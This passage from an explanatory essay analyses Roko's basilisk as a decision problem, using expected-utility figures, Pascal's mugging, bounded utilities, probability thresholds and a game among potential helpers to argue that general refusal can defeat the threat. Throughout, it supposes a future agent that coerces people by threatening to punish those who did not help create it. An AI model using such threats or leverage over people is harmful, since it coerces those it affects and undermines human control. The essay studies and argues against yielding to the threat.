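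This reply works only if the two probabilities are very close, though they needn't be exactly equal. At *h* = 1 trillion, a difference of more than 2 in a trillion would make her comply. Nobody can estimate the behavior of imaginary agents that precisely, so the calculation may depend on a figure she has more or less invented. If she has real evidence that one kind of agent is more likely, the opposing threats won't cancel out.

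Another reply is that utilities have limits. Perhaps nothing that could happen to Alice is more than 1,000 units worse than her present life. Then she needs a *p* of at least 1 in 500 before she complies, whatever Bob threatens. But someone with such a limit must care very little about the difference between two outcomes near it, even if one involves a thousand years of suffering and the other a million. It is also hard to say where the limit should be, and with a limit of 10 million, a very small *p* is again enough for Alice to comply.

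Threats from present agents raise the same problem. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our world to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He called this *Pascal's mugging*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. The mugger's story is almost certainly false. But if the victim doesn't lower its probability as fast as the mugger raises the stakes, a victim who maximizes expected utility will pay.

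The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the more people a stranger threatens, the less likely we should think it is that the stranger can carry out the threat, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. This argument gives Alice a reason to discount a stranger's threat against multitudes, but not Bob's threat against her alone.

She could also ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000. But a person who ignored every risk that small would never fasten her seat belt, because the risk on each trip is tiny, even though the risks add up over a lifetime of driving. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities must either give up any sure benefit for a minute chance of something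 vastly better, sometimes pass up enormous gains to avoid a minute increase in risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Alice can reasonably find the argument from huge punishments hard to refute. But the same reasoning would make her obey the stranger who wants five dollars, and then the next stranger, who wants her to do the reverse. If she would refuse them, and has no better evidence for Bob, she has the same grounds for refusing him.

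### A threatener who needs people to comply

Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, Roko's agent may not exist unless people help to create it. Let *e* be the chance that Bob comes to exist if Alice refuses, and *s* the chance that he then punishes her. Her *p* is *e* × *s*. Until now she could treat *e* as a fact about the future, but in Roko's case it depends on what other people do.

If Bob can't exist without Alice's help, *e* is zero. She can safely refuse, because Bob will then never exist to punish her. This is true however large *h* is, and even if *s* is 1.

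Now suppose that 100 people, including Alice, could help, and that Bob will come to exist only if at least 50 of them do. If exactly 49 of the others comply, Alice's choice determines whether Bob exists. She gets 0 if she refuses and −2 if she complies. If fewer than 49 of the others comply, he won't exist either way, and complying would still lose her 2. She gains by complying only if at least 50 others do, in which case Bob will exist even if she refuses.

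So what she should do depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose each of them complies independently with probability *r*, and Bob would certainly punish anyone who refuses.

| Chance that each of the others complies | *e*, if Alice refuses | Her expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | comply |
| about 46% | 0.2 | 2 | either |
| 40% | about 0.02 | about 0.2 | refuse |
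| 0% | 0 | 0 | refuse |

Each person does best by doing what they expect everyone else to do, so universal compliance and universal refusal are both equilibria. Everyone loses 2 in the first and nothing in the second, so the whole group is better off refusing. Depositors in a sound bank are in a similar position, since they may all leave their money in or all rush to withdraw it, depending on what they expect the others to do. If Alice expects the others to refuse, she doesn't need to be unusually brave to refuse too, because complying would mean losing 2 for protection from an agent that won't exist.

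Refusal doesn't have to be unanimous, since Bob never comes into existence if 51 of the 100 people refuse. Those who refuse can also help one another by saying openly that they won't comply. General refusal works against this Bob even if he would have punished everyone who refused, whereas it works against a threatener who already exists only if he notices it and concludes that threatening them is pointless.

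It can work against very large punishments too. If each of the other 99 complies with probability one in four, the chance that at least 50 do is about 4 in 100 million. Even with *h* at 10 million, Alice's expected loss from refusing is only about 0.4. But this depends on her being right about the others. If there is even a one in a million chance that fear will spread through the group and make everyone else comply, her expected loss rises by 10, and complying looks better again.

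General refusal is also much less effective if Bob needs only a few helpers. Suppose any one of a million people could build him alone, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being willing. Almost everyone would refuse, but at least one person would almost certainly build him.

Finally, people may create Bob for reasons that have nothing to do with his threat. The politician in the earlier example can win his election without the help of the officials he has threatened, and a company may build a powerful machine because it expects to make money from it. In such cases *e* stays high even if everybody ignores the threat, and Alice's safety depends on *s*, the chance that Bob would punish her once he existed.
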